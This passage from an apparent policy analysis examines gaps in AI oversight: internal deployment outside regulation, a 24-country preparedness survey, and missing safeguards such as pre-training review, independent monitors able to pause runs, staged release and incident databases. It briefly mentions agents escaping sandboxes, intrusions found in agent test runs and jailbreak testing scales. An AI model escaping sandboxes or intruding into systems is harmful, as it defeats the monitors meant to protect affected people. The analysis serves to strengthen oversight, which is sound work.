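The summer in California is the hardest part of this story to oversee. Companies often run in-house "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, staff can sometimes rewrite a model's instructions, and a model may be able to start training runs or direct other models. Tests of the version on sale are weak evidence of how such a system behaves.

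European law might cover the summer if the company's staff in the EU also used the model. The paper points out that the AI Act applies to systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and that the act's preamble treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. This argument is plausible for a model that writes the company's products. But the same passage exempts models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights, although the exemption may not apply to models with systemic risk.

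According to the paper, the AI Office will probably receive only a company's general safety framework for internal models, because the code requires detailed reports only for models placed on the market. This seems inconsistent with the paper's first argument, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed report should be due as well.

Another problem is that developers decide which changes to a model are large enough to need a new assessment. If retraining makes a model 2 per cent more successful at a hacking test each week, no single change looks important. Over a 13-week quarter, however,

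1.02^13 ≈ 1.29

and the model has become 29 per cent more successful. A better rule would require a new assessment once the total change since the last one passes a fixed limit.

New York might be able to adopt such a rule without a new statute, since its new office can write regulations, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes. Under both state laws, large developers are expected to review their risk assessments before using a model extensively in-house, but neither law defines "extensively". The office could also try to define it.

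Officials also can't ask about a model they don't know exists. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would let the Energy Department demand code, training data and weights. But its ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only when the model leaves the developer's custody. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* warns that a company could break the bill's rules in-house for years without anyone noticing.

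A simple improvement would be to require the state summaries to list every model in internal use above the compute threshold. Charnock and colleagues proposed disclosures on capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance, partly for these private reports. The state would still depend on the company's honesty, but a list is easier to prove false than a vague summary.

### How prepared 24 countries are

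The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries, including some that are not in the table. Thirteen were high-income, eight were upper-middle-income and three were poorer. Its researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country using public information up to 31 August 2026, mainly laws and official records. They used the answers to grade each country in 22 areas, from S (the best) down to D.

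The grades depend on key arrangements rather than the number of yeses. To get an S or an A for controlling deployment, for example, a country needs arrangements for suspending or withdrawing AI systems, and its authorities must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted one since 2024. The report describes S and A grades as "relatively stable arrangements".

| Area | Countries with an S or A, out of 24 |
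|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Registering systems, auditing activity and detecting anomalies | 6 |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | 6 |
| Reducing risks and controlling deployment | 5 |

Across the 22 areas, countries did best on institutions and organisation, where 51 per cent of the grades were S or A, compared with 34 per cent for technical safety and evaluation and 27 per cent for accountability. Countries seem to find it easier to write standards than to control a particular system.

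A "no" in the report means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a secretive government may look less prepared than it is. The countries are not a random sample, and the report warns against applying the results to others. The report also counts EU law separately for France, Germany and Italy, so if six countries get a "yes", a single regulation could account for three of them. It gives no overall scores or rankings.

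None of the assessment's 130 questions covers whether anybody reviews a training run before it starts or oversees a model that a company uses only in-house. Most of the laws also leave out these two stages. The results therefore can't show how common those gaps are, though they support the view that incident reporting and control over release are weak in many countries.

### Why four checks are missing

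Nobody reviews frontier training runs in advance, mainly because no law gives anyone the power to refuse one. A new law would solve only part of the problem, because reviewers would also need a way to predict specific dangers. The FDA relies on animal tests for this when it reviews a first human trial, but no equally good method exists for AI.

The research version would transfer better. A review board can't predict every injury either, but it can refuse a study whose leaders haven't reduced the risks or planned for trouble. Reviewers of a training run could ask whether independent testers have attacked the sandbox, who may stop the run, and which results would require stopping it. Universities run their own boards, but a federal office oversees them and can suspend their research. AI companies have no such supervisor, so their reviewers should come from outside the company.

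No outside monitor can stop a run, for legal and institutional reasons. METR and Apollo work inside companies under agreements that don't let them stop anything, and few experts are independent of the industry. Creating a monitor with that power is more urgent than developing a better test, because OpenAI's alarm worked on 27 June but its staff let the run continue.

Funding need not be an obstacle, because fees on developers could pay for monitors whom the state chooses. New York will divide the cost of its new office among the large developers, and under the New York State Senate's text, a company that doesn't pay its share may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The FDA also depends heavily on fees from drug companies.

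The monitor's authority would carry over from medicine, but its schedule and statistics would have to change. Data monitoring committees typically meet every few months, but agents can organise within hours. A training run also has no placebo group, and one escape may be reason enough to stop. Nuclear power offers a closer model, because American regulators keep inspectors at the plants. An AI monitor could have the power to pause a run for two days on reasonable suspicion and need a regulator's approval for anything longer. Two days is less than 2 per cent of a 120-day run, so an occasional false alarm would delay it only slightly.

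Drug companies expose more people to a drug only as the evidence improves. AI companies sometimes release a model to a small group first, but no law requires them to do this or sets the results they need before releasing it more widely. The main reason is that no reliable test exists.

*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, estimates how large such a test would have to be. If a fraction p of attackers could get dangerous help from a model, the chance that n independent test teams all fail is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 per cent confident that the true fraction is below p, that chance must be no more than 5 per cent, which requires about

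n = 3/p

teams. Developers today usually rely on three to ten experts. If ten separate teams tried and all failed, that would rule out only a success rate above about 26 per cent. Ruling out one in 1,000 would take 3,000 teams. The essay puts the cost at $3 billion if each team has $1 million to spend, or about 100 times its figure for a phase 3 drug trial.

Even a test on that scale might not be reassuring. The essay imagines 100,000 amateur attackers in the world and proposes 300,000 attempts to show that fewer than one in 100,000 can succeed. If the true rate were just under that limit, one attacker might still succeed and could publish the method for the rest to copy. The formula assumes that outcomes are independent, which suits drugs better than jailbreaks because side effects don't spread from patient to patient in this way.

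The essay acknowledges that drug trials look for harm to the people who take the drug, not for ways to use it against others. Staged release should therefore catch accidents and bad advice reasonably well, since a few thousand ordinary users will run into many of the same problems as a few million. It is a poor test for deliberate misuse, because the trusted partners who get a model first are the least likely to attack anyone with it. Staged release can't work for models with open weights.

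There is no official public incident database, mostly for legal reasons. The FDA publishes the side-effect reports it receives, with names removed. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and will publish only anonymous totals, and their definitions of an incident leave out most accidents. Legislators could widen these definitions fairly easily. SB 53 already uses a broader one in its whistleblower rules, which includes the theft of a model's weights when it damages property but hurts nobody.

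Private databases such as the AI Incident Database collect public reports, so they could not have listed the Medicare breach during the 97 days before it became public. An official database could include such cases sooner if the law required developers to report them.

The medical reporting system would transfer well to AI and could work better there. AI developers record their agents' runs, so they could calculate accident rates, which the FDA can't do from its reports. Anthropic's first search, for example, found about one intrusion for every 47,000 test runs. If every developer counted accidents and runs the same way and reported both, outsiders could see whether accidents were becoming rarer. Officials might need to withhold technical details until the victim had repaired the flaw, as security researchers already do, but repairs usually take weeks or months and don't justify keeping the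 whole report secret.
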